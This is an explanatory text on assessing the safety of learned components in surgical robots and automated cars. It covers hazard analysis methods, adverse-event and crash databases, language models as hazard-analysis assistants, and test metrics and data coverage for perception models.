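P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, meaning that someone is exposed to a hazard. P₂ is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. Suppose that in one operation in 200, blood hides the wound edge from a stitching robot's camera and the needle keeps moving. If the needle injures a vessel in one in 100 such situations, the probability of that injury is 1/200 × 1/100, or one in 20,000 operations.

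Separating P₁ from P₂ helps engineers see where a safety measure would act. A second camera angle lowers P₁, while a slower needle lowers P₂ by giving the surgeon more time to intervene. P₂ therefore includes part of what the car industry calls controllability, as well as the effects of chance and the patient's anatomy.

Both probabilities are hard to estimate for learned software. P₁ depends on how often the robot meets tissue unlike its training examples, which nobody knows before the robot enters service. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires a list of the possible consequences, so that decisions can be based on severity. The standard also lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same robot.

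### Multiplying scores in failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from STPA. Analysts divide the system into parts, ask how each part could fail, and follow the effects upwards. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes. They scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplied the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. A failed switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, which tied for the highest.

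The objection to this calculation is that the scores are ordinal, so they rank the levels without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. On the probability scale that Sulaman and colleagues used, 1 stands for 0.01% and 5 for 50%, so a fivefold difference in score represents a 5,000-fold difference in probability.

The ranking can therefore depend on arbitrary labels. In the same study, an attacker posing as a measuring device scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, while faulty object detection that left the driver without a warning scored 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. If the top severity class were labeled 10 instead of 5, the order of the classes would be unchanged, but the attack would score 30 and rank higher than the detection fault. Teams can reduce this problem by reviewing every failure in the top severity class, whatever its score.

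ISO 26262 in effect adds its ratings. This is easier to defend if each class stands for roughly ten times as much as the one below, because adding the class numbers then has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities. Tenfold steps are plausible for the probability of a driving situation, but there is no natural sense in which an injury with uncertain survival is ten times as severe as one with probable survival.

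### What comparisons of the methods have found

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Both advocate the method, and independent results are less one-sided. Sulaman and colleagues found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA on the same collision avoidance system. Thirteen hazards were on both lists, eight were found only by FMEA, and nine only by STPA.

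The overlap gives a rough idea of how many hazards both methods missed. STPA found 13 of FMEA's 21 hazards, or 62%. If it also found 62% of all the hazards, the total would be 22 / 0.62, or about 36, compared with the 30 on the combined list. This assumes that the methods miss hazards independently, but some hazards are probably obvious under either method, in which case the true total is higher than 36.

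*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared three methods by having 21 students use them. One method, fault tree analysis, starts from an accident or failure and branches down into the combinations of events that could cause it. The students worked in three groups of seven, and every group applied each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

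| Method | Mean share of safety requirements | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements, both in total and per minute, but it took the longest, which conflicts with the claim of lower cost. The three shares add up to 100%, so they appear to compare the lengths of the groups' lists. They do not measure how much of a complete, independently checked list each method would find. The students also had little experience with safety analysis, and none of the three systems was described as containing a learned component.

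Neither comparison shows that any one method makes the others unnecessary. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2022) compared the four methods on automatic emergency braking and discussed combining them. The eight hazards that only FMEA found are a good reason to combine methods.

### Language models as assistants

Hazard analysis is slow, so researchers have tried using language models for parts of it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on individual STPA tasks in tests on analyses by engineers and researchers, but rating risks has proved much harder for language models.

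In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed in industrial projects under ISO 26262. All the cases involve the same malfunction, unintended drive force, in different traffic situations. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. Each model described the hazard and then rated severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the integrity level.

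The models were good at naming the people at risk but weak at describing how the accident would unfold. Another language model scored these descriptions from 0 to 1, and no model averaged more than 0.20. On integrity levels, the best macro-F1 score was 0.261 out of 1. Macro-F1 averages performance over the levels, counting rare levels as much as common ones. The models were particularly weak on controllability, where the best score was 0.216, compared with 0.514 for severity.

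Errors that make a hazard look harmless are the most dangerous, because engineers may then give the hazard too little attention. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C were rated QM. A written explanation is no sign that a rating is right, since this figure rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

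In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) relied less on the language model to make the analysis complete. Their software creates a blank entry for every command and every kind of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill in the entry or explain why it does not apply. The tool generated between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But a language model also draws up the control structure, so if it omits a controller, the software creates no entries for that controller's commands. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an apparently strong early result disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

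In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) collected error rates from earlier studies. Experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. When four models were used to automate HAZOP, a method of looking for deviations from the intended design, only 19% to 37% of their scenarios made sense.

Siddique's main concern is that engineers who start from a model's draft list of hazards may spend most of their time checking its entries and too little looking for hazards it left out. Siddique supports this with research on automation bias and a mathematical model, but did not measure the effect in hazard analysis. A simple precaution is for engineers to write their own list before they see the model's.

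### Depending on the analysts' imagination

Critics could object that every method in this section finds only what the analysts think of. Defenders reply that a method structures the search. For example, STPA requires analysts to examine the duration of each continuous command, so they have to consider brakes releasing too soon even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a more formal version of step 4 is more repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws, although its extra rules take longer to teach.

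A structured hazard analysis prompts analysts to ask specific questions, but they must still work out the answers themselves. In the STPA analysis that Sulaman and colleagues used, the entry for a brake signal that stops too soon reads "not applicable". Leveson and Thomas, in an aircraft example, list brakes that release too early as unsafe. The difference may arise because the first analysis treats the signal as a single command rather than as continuous braking, but it shows how a modelling choice can keep analysts from examining a possible hazard.

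Defenders also point out that an analysis can change with experience. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to reconsider their list of hazards whenever they find an important unsafe command that fits none of them. Werling and colleagues update their ratings as data come in, and after release they can switch the system off on particular stretches of road. An early omission is therefore less serious if someone notices it before it injures anyone. Updating an analysis also requires engineers to learn from failures outside their own company, but Siddique notes that liability and trade secrets usually keep incident databases closed to outsiders.

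## Accident reports as a guide to which outcomes matter

Engineers can use public accident records to quantify harm without assigning a value to every possible outcome. If 1,000 reports involve a sparking instrument and 170 of those also involve an injured patient, an analyst can start with a count of incidents and a rough estimate of their severity. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend using such records to direct work on learned software towards the situations in which people get hurt.

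For surgical robots, the main public source is MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It contains adverse event reports, which describe suspected device-related deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file them, while doctors and patients may file voluntarily.

### Fourteen years of robotic surgery

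In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues analysed the MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They searched more than 2.9 million records for the names of robots and their makers, then removed entries with duplicate database keys, leaving 10,624 reports.

Most of the useful detail was in free text, so the team wrote software to extract it. The software combined dictionaries of complications, operations, instruments and malfunctions with grammar rules. It also detected negation, so "no injury occurred" would not count as an injury. The researchers checked the output of each step by hand. They found 160 reports that described an injury but were labeled "malfunction" or "other".

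US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years, which works out at one report for every 164 operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, and the remaining 1,028 had another label or none. The study's breakdown of malfunctions makes it possible to rank them in several ways:

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Injuries per 100 reports | Switches to a non-robotic technique |
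|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fall into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 7.6 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 17.4 | 18 |
| Instruments move or switch on or off unintentionally | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 4.8 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 4.3 | 330 |
| Video or imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 | 6.5 | 145 |

Some reports belong in more than one row. Another 5,092 reports fell into an "other" category. These mostly involved broken cables and instruments, and they included 55 injuries and one death.

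Falling pieces were reported most often, but reports of arcing include the most injuries because arcing can burn tissue. Unintended operation has the most deaths, but only two, so one more death in another category could produce a tie. System errors look minor on all three measures, but they caused by far the most switches to another technique and accounted for 231 of the 334 system restarts. In a system error, the robot's own checks have usually detected a fault and stopped it, so the patient is more likely to have a longer operation than an injury.

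The order of the surgical specialties also depends on the measure. Gynaecology produced 3,194 reports and head and neck surgery only 71, but surgeons used robots far more often in gynaecology. For 2007 to 2013, Alemzadeh and colleagues divided the counts by the number of operations:

| Events per 100,000 operations | Gynaecology, urology and general surgery | Heart, chest, head and neck surgery |
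|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5.7 | 52.2 |
| Injuries | 71.5 | 91.0 |
| Switches to a non-robotic technique | 29.2 | 89.7 |

The difference in injuries could be due to chance, but the ninefold difference in deaths is too large for that. The difference in deaths still does not measure how dangerous the robot is, because heart operations are risky with or without one and surgeons in these fields had less practice with robots. The researchers also had to estimate the number of operations in the second group by subtracting the other specialties from the total.

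Because these robots were teleoperated, the study does not measure the reliability of learned components. A developer of a stitching robot could use the study to judge how serious a burn or a lost fragment is, but not to predict how often learned software would choose the wrong path.

### Missing, duplicate and mislabelled reports

Many malfunctions are never reported to MAUDE. In studies by individual hospitals, robots malfunctioned in 3% of operations on average, about six times the 0.46% that Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated from MAUDE. Part of the gap may come from minor faults that hospitals noted but did not have to report.

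Reporting also rises with publicity. In 2013, when the press was covering robotic surgery and the FDA had publicly expressed concern about it, the agency received 996 reports of deaths and injuries, about two thirds of the 14-year total. When events are counted by date of operation, the rate had stayed close to 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 operations since 2007. At that rate, 996 events would require 1.2 million operations in one year, so many of the reports presumably concerned operations from earlier years. Reports of broken instruments had also jumped in 2012, when the manufacturer changed its reporting practices.

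Under-reporting would not change a ranking if every type of event were under-reported at the same rate. The study's preprint, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015), assumes that the unreported events resemble the reported ones. This assumption is doubtful when comparing malfunctions with injuries, because a hospital is more likely to report a patient's burn than a screen that froze but worked again after a restart.

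Duplicate reports inflate the counts. A hospital must report a device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must then file its own report. Removing repeated database keys does not remove these duplicates, because the two reports have different keys. Conversely, a single report can summarise many events. Ensign and Cohen (2017) warn in *A Primer to the Structure, Content and Linkage* that people who use the files without knowing their structure can make errors.

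Reports can also be mislabeled. In a sample of 1,000 medical device reports that appeared to involve a death, 23% were labeled as something else or had no label. Some of these may have been correct, because according to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a report should count as a death only if the person filing it believes the device was or may have been a factor.

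Even a correctly labelled report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm. Alemzadeh and colleagues examined 86 death reports filed up to 2012. The people who filed them attributed 43 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's history and six to staff mistakes, and gave no cause for the other 27. By contrast, 254 of 410 injury reports involved a device malfunction.

The FDA says that MAUDE data are not meant for calculating rates or comparing devices, partly because the database does not record how often each device is used. Alemzadeh and colleagues took the missing usage data from the manufacturer's figures and described their rates as lower bounds. That description is reasonable for malfunctions but less certain for deaths caused by the robot, because many of the reported deaths had other causes.

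### Reports since 2013

MAUDE received 66,651 reports on da Vinci robots between January 2015 and June 2025, against an estimated 15.9 million operations. That is about 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55 of injuries and three of deaths. The older study's overall rate was about 609 per 100,000, but the two rates are hard to compare because the newer one appears to be based on operations worldwide and the older one only on those in the United States.

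The proportion of reports that involve harm depends on which reports are included. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* (2024) uses a dataset of 4,568 reports, 46% of which involved harm to a patient. In the larger collections, deaths and injuries made up about 14%. An engineer who took the smaller dataset as typical would greatly overestimate how often a reported problem hurts someone.

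In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 problems in 521 reports from 2017 to 2021 on robots that help surgeons replace hip joints. Hardware failures accounted for 304 problems and software failures for 52. But of the 75 problems that led surgeons to abandon the robot, 32 were software failures and only four were hardware failures. A surgical team can often replace a broken handle, but a robot cannot guide the surgeon if it cannot match the patient's bone to the scan.

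In *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, Rowe and Rowe (2026) found 140 reports on joint-replacement robots between July 2012 and December 2025. The ROSA Recon robot had 46 reports and MAKO had 45. These similar counts do not show that the two are equally reliable, since one may have been used in many more operations.

Records kept by the machines avoid some of these problems. UroToday's *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (2025) describes an analysis of the manufacturer's data on 1,835,192 da Vinci operations in 2022, covering alerts, abandoned operations and switches to other techniques. Automatic alerts do not depend on anyone filing a report, and the same data include the number of operations. However, outside researchers depend on the manufacturer for access.

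None of these studies isolates learned components, and the FDA's list of MAUDE fields has no entry for them. The closest case is TruDi, which is a navigation system for sinus surgery, not a robot. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News in February 2026, counted seven malfunction reports and one injury report in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added machine learning to TruDi in 2021. Since then, the FDA has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, all unconfirmed.

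The rise in reported malfunctions deserves investigation, but the reports do not show that AI caused it, as Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* cautions. More surgeons may have used the device, or surgeons may have become more willing to report problems. Comparing the number of operations before and after AI was added would test the first explanation. Investigators would need the device's output from an operation to find out whether the algorithm had misled the surgeon.

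### Ranking crashes by number, deaths and cost

Road crashes are easier to sort because the police record so many of them. In 2007, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published a typology of 37 pre-crash scenarios. Each is defined by what the vehicles were doing and the critical event just before the crash, such as a car approaching a stopped vehicle ahead. Engineers can use these scenarios directly because an automated car has to respond to the situation before the impact.

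The agency ranked the scenarios by number of crashes, economic cost and functional years lost. The last measure adds the years of life lost to fatal injuries and the years of reduced capacity after other injuries. Running into a stopped vehicle was the most frequent scenario. Loss of control ranked first in both cost and years lost, since such crashes tend to be more severe.

These invented figures show how the priorities can diverge:

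| Scenario | Crashes | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a stopped vehicle ahead | 1,000 | 1 | $12 million |
| Driver loses control | 300 | 4 | $15 million |
| Car hits a crossing pedestrian | 50 | 5 | $7 million |

Each scenario ranks first in one column. The ranking by cost also depends on what the analyst includes. Suppose the economic cost covers repairs, medical care and lost work, but not the value of life itself. If the analyst adds $10 million for each death, the totals become $22 million, $55 million and $57 million, and the pedestrian scenario moves from last place to first.

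A team that wants to reduce insurance claims might therefore start with crashes involving stopped vehicles, while one that wants to prevent deaths would start with those involving pedestrians. Neither team can choose from the accident data alone, because the ranking depends on how much weight people give to different kinds of harm.

### Disengagements as early evidence

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report accidents and disengagements, which occur when control passes from the software to a human test driver. These reports provided some of the first public evidence about learned components on the road, whereas police crash records mostly describe human drivers.

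In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed reports from September 2014 to November 2016. The 144 cars had driven 1,116,605 miles, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents, or one for every 127 disengagements. The companies had not published their designs, so the researchers used STPA to draw a general control structure. They used keywords in the reports to assign each disengagement to a part of that structure.

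The researchers attributed 64% of disengagements to learned components, with about 44% due to perception and 20% to planning and control. These figures depend on a broad definition of perception problems, which included disengagements caused by rain, sun glare or undetected roadworks, and some caused by a "recklessly behaving road user". They left out Tesla because most of its reports gave no identifiable cause.

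The 64% also appears to cover only about a quarter of the disengagements. Apart from Tesla, the breakdown by cause lists only Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo, which together reported 1,431 disengagements. Their individual percentages imply that 921 of these, or 64%, involved learned components. The breakdown omits Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, which reported nearly two thirds of all disengagements but drove only 0.4% of the miles.

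Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. Waymo had one accident for every 18 disengagements, while Delphi had one accident in 572 disengagements. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) distinguishes disengagements started by the car, by the driver or as part of a planned test, which companies did not always separate before 2018. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the state's data omit the type of road. It also warns that drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a car, which would lower the count even if the software had not improved.

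Waymo later took a more informative approach in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles. When a test driver took over, engineers simulated what would have happened if the driver had not, and recorded whether the car would have touched another road user. This separates cautious interventions from those that prevented a collision, although the results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

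### A frequent small injury and a rare death

Engineers can compare frequent and rare events by multiplying each event's probability by the harm it causes, which gives the expected harm.

Suppose a surgical robot causes a small burn in one operation in 1,000, and each burn adds five days to the patient's recovery. The expected harm from burns is 5/1,000 = 0.005 days per operation. Suppose the robot also causes a death in one operation in 200,000, with an average loss of 20 years of life, or 7,300 days. The expected harm from deaths is 7,300/200,000 = 0.0365 days per operation. Deaths are 200 times rarer than burns but contribute about seven times as much expected harm.

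Under-reporting can reverse this result. If hospitals report every death but only one burn in ten, the true rate of burns is one in 100 operations. The expected harm from burns then rises to 0.05 days per operation, more than the expected harm from deaths. The calculation also treats a day of slow recovery as equal to a day of lost life, which many people would reject.

A new robot's own record would be little help in estimating the rate of rare events such as deaths. If the true death rate were one in 200,000 operations, there would be a 99.5% chance of seeing no deaths in the first 1,000. Developers therefore have to use estimates from older machines, which works only if the new machine has similar accidents.

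### Accidents without a precedent

Some accidents become possible only with a new machine. Robots for hip replacement often need pins or screws in the patient's bones so that the software can match the bones to a scan. Graefe and colleagues point out that the bone can fracture at a pin site, or a broken piece of a pin can stay in the body. Neither can happen in a manual operation that uses no pins. In seven of the problems they counted, the artificial hip socket sat deeper in the bone than the software showed.

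On the road, a new cause can lead to a familiar kind of crash. Banerjee and colleagues describe a self-driving car that stopped at a junction and then crept forward to sense the traffic. The driver behind misread the movement and hit the car. A typology based on vehicle positions would group this with other rear-end collisions. An engineer who looked only at the category would miss the car's unusual behaviour, which a software change might correct.

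Accident records from human drivers and surgeons are more useful for estimating the severity of accidents than their frequency. A pedestrian hit at 50 kilometres an hour suffers much the same injuries whether a person or a computer was driving. But how often pedestrians are hit depends on the driver, so a frequency measured with human drivers may be badly wrong for learned software. Severity can also change if people take longer to notice the harm. For example, a surgeon who cuts a vessel may see the bleeding at once, but one supervising several automated steps might not realise as quickly.

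Hazard analysis may identify an accident that has no precedent, but engineers then have to estimate its probability without past cases to count. Once the machine is in use, the first reports of such an accident may not fit any existing category. In the 14-year study of surgical robots, almost half of all reports were labelled "other", so analysts looking for a new kind of accident would have to read the descriptions as well as count the reports in each category.

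## Testing learned models on data

Hazard analysis and accident records help engineers decide which failures matter. To estimate how often a learned component fails, developers run it on labelled data, such as images in which people have marked every pedestrian, and count its mistakes. But the count is of little use until someone works out how many mistakes the car or the patient can tolerate.

### From a stop sign to a test score

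The University of York's AMLAS method derives such limits in six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a detector of stop signs in camera images. The example does not test a real car.

The first stage, scoping, starts with the vehicle. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing by the number of signs along those miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames as the car approaches, so the engineers also work out how many of those frames the rest of the software needs, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. They arrive at three requirements for the detector:

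- It finds a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.
- It reports a non-existent stop sign in less than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second stage turns these into a requirement on the model's score. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, counting a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box enough. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this score over types of object. Paterson and colleagues require a mAP of at least 0.90 within specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

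This translation can lose part of the original requirement. A detector that finds 90% of signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes despite missing the first requirement of 95%. Paterson and colleagues therefore tell developers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three requirements. They also list the choice of metrics as an open question.

The third stage sets requirements for the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. It also keeps a verification set away from the developers, because repeated tuning against the same images would make the model look better than it is.

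In the fourth stage, developers train many candidate models and choose one by weighing missed signs against false detections. In the fifth, they test it on the verification set, which deliberately includes difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They also add artificial fog until the mAP drops below 0.90, then compare that amount of fog with what they expect on the road. In the sixth stage, deployment, they repeat the tests on the car's computer, which may need a compressed model that stores its weights less precisely.

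*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system that stops for pedestrians. Another team applied it to software that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, and found the first two stages especially hard. People generally agree on whether a stop sign is present, but clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe before they could write a requirement.

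### ISO/PAS 8800 and the missing targets

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification for AI in road vehicles that supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while ordinary code that prepares its inputs remains under ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers datasets, from their requirements to their maintenance. Developers have to link each safety requirement on the model to requirements on the data, monitor the model in service, and approve any modified version again before release.

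Abbaspour and colleagues use the specification to derive requirements for a model that decides whether a road is suitable for hands-free driving. The model must be right at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and be about equally accurate on urban, suburban and rural roads. These limits show why a requirement needs a clear unit. At five outputs a second, the model produces 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 wrong outputs, but the second limit seems to allow only one. If the second limit counts episodes of error rather than individual outputs, a single error lasting six minutes would satisfy both.

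Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 starts too late because it assumes engineers have divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The two older standards don't make clear how to do this for cars at Level 3 and above. AMLAS has a similar gap, since it leaves most of the vehicle-level analysis to other methods. A team could therefore follow either document carefully and still test its model against an error rate that nobody had linked to the risk of injury.

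### Three sensors and a shared cause

BMW's engineers derive component targets from the car's design. In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, the limit was 5 failures to react per 10 million encounters. Demonstrating this for the whole car would take about two million staged encounters without a failure. The engineers propose giving the camera, radar and lidar separate learned trackers, and braking when at least two of the three output a braking request.

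If each of three sensors misses an obstacle with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two miss it is about 3*p*². Setting this equal to 5 in 10 million gives a *p* of about 4 in 10,000. Under the estimation method described below, about 2,450 encounters without a miss would support that figure for one sensor, and a test of that size is feasible.

Werling and colleagues also work through an example with test results. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The engineers estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), so that a sensor with no misses in a short test does not count as perfect. The estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and the probability that at least two sensors fail together is

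p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

That is 1.1 failures in 100,000 encounters. Testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

Now suppose that something blinds all three sensors once in 1,000 encounters, in addition to their separate errors. The probability becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000011 ≈ 0.00101

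This is about 101 failures in 100,000 encounters, roughly 90 times the earlier figure. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause, so improving any one sensor would make little difference.

The original test could easily have missed this cause. Even if it occurs once in 1,000 encounters on average, it has a 37% chance of not occurring in a particular set of 1,000. Engineers would need about 300,000 encounters without seeing it to show with 95% confidence that it is rarer than one in 100,000. Voting therefore saves test data only if engineers have other good reasons to believe that the errors are independent.

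In BMW's example, the sensors work on different physical principles and the trackers are trained on separate datasets, which makes them less likely to make the same mistakes. Neither measure guarantees that their failures are independent. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have difficulty telling a stationary object from its background. Suppose that one object in ten is stationary, and that each sensor misses 2% of stationary objects and no others. Each sensor then misses 0.2% of all objects, so an engineer who assumed independence would expect both to miss 4 objects in a million. If the misses are independent among stationary objects, the true figure is 40. Engineers can avoid this error by estimating failure rates separately for stationary and moving objects. BMW includes such dependencies in its simulation of risk for the whole vehicle.

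### Which mistakes matter

Like an average loss, a test score can hide dangerous mistakes. A detector that finds 19 of 20 pedestrians has a recall of 95% whether the one it missed was stepping into the car's path or standing behind a fence. *The missing link* (2021) addresses this by defining hazardous patterns in advance, such as a missed object within 20 metres of the car, and leaving harmless mistakes out of the safety argument.

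Other researchers weight mistakes by how dangerous they are. In *EPSM* (2025), Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues multiply the criticality of each missed object by the severity of a possible collision. For a vehicle on a collision course, criticality rises from almost 0 at four seconds before impact to almost 1 at one second. They estimate severity from injury statistics. For a 40-year-old pedestrian, their formula gives a 34% chance of serious injury at 30 kilometres an hour and 80% at 50. They also give the worst miss in a scene 16 times the weight of most others.

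One study tested a safety metric for object detection on 159 accident scenarios, using simulated detections rather than a real network's output. In one scenario, a car approaching a junction failed to detect another vehicle coming from the left. The F1 score, a standard combination of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector found most of the other objects. The safety metric fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicles drew closer.

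But this metric would not fully solve the problem of the fence, because its formula has no term for barriers. It treats any pedestrian within about five or six metres as fully critical, since people can change direction suddenly. This is cautious, but a detector could lose points for missing people who cannot reach the road.

The position of a detected object also matters. If a detector places a lorry one metre too far away, the car may brake too late, while placing it one metre too close is usually less dangerous. Standard overlap scores can treat the two errors as equal. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that penalises a predicted box for leaving part of the object uncovered or for being too far from the car. Across a set of detectors, mAP accounted for about half of the variation in simulated collision rates (correlation 0.699), and a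 combined score that included this measure accounted for about 86% (correlation 0.925).

The choice of measure can change an engineering decision. Liao and colleagues evaluated detectors at a junction in Germany, with and without data from roadside sensors. For detectors using only lidar, adding the roadside data raised the ordinary score from 57.0% to 67.5%. The safety-weighted score rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%, because the combined system tended to place vehicles slightly too far away. A team looking only at the ordinary score would greatly overestimate the benefit.

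### A missed frame and a run of missed frames

Missing a pedestrian in one frame is usually harmless, because the car gets another image a fraction of a second later. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that keeps track of an object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. In the paper's example of a stopped car ahead, five more misses lead to a crash.

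Consecutive frames look much alike, so whatever causes a detector to miss a sign in one frame often causes it to miss the sign in the next. A detector that misses 5% of frames can therefore miss 14 in a row, which would be almost impossible if the misses were random. Suppose a branch hides one stop sign in 20 throughout the car's approach, and the detector finds all the other signs in every frame. If the team pools the frames from all the signs, the detector meets the 95% requirement in the AMLAS example, even though it never detects the hidden signs. Checking the requirement separately for each sign would reveal the failure.

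At speed, losing sight of the vehicle ahead can be dangerous even if the gap in perception is short. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined the effect of such gaps. On motorways, gaps of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by an average of 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 17 metres, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle ahead had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object.

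Developers can also write requirements that cover several frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a formal language for this. One of its example requirements is that a car driving towards the self-driving car must also have been present in the previous frame. A program can then search recorded data for violations.

### Checking what the data cover

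The number of images in a dataset is a poor measure of the variety of conditions in it. The AMLAS example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and Paterson and colleagues require examples of every viable one. A set of 100,000 images could consist mostly of clean signs in dry daylight and include no examples of hundreds of combinations.

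A less demanding test checks that every pair of values, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign, occurs somewhere in the data. There are only 183 such pairs, and one image can cover 15 of them. But a dataset could pass this test and still contain no image that combines fog, low light and a partly hidden sign, one of the difficult cases that Paterson and colleagues add for verification. No test of this kind can reveal a condition that the engineers left off their list.

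A verification set contains a larger share of difficult cases than the system meets in service, so its raw error rate is not the rate to expect there. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the probability of an error on a random input, weighting the results by how often each kind of input occurs in use.

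Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians in fog and 0.2% in clear weather, and that half the test images show fog. Its miss rate on the test set is 2.1%. In a city where 2% of encounters happen in fog, the expected rate is 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 4%, or about 0.28%. If the company expands to a coastal city where 15% of encounters happen in fog, the expected rate there is about 0.77%, although the model has not changed.

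This is a mild form of distribution shift, in which the inputs in service differ from those in the test data. Reweighting works here because the test included both kinds of weather. It would not help with snow if no test image contained any, because there would be no miss rate to weight. The nuScenes dataset, which Liao and colleagues used to compare nine detectors, comes from Boston and Singapore, so scores on it are only weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a third city. In the AMLAS example, removing German signs would still leave other differences from British roads, where cars drive on the left. Some systems detect unfamiliar inputs during operation, but developers still need data from the new place to measure how well the model works there.

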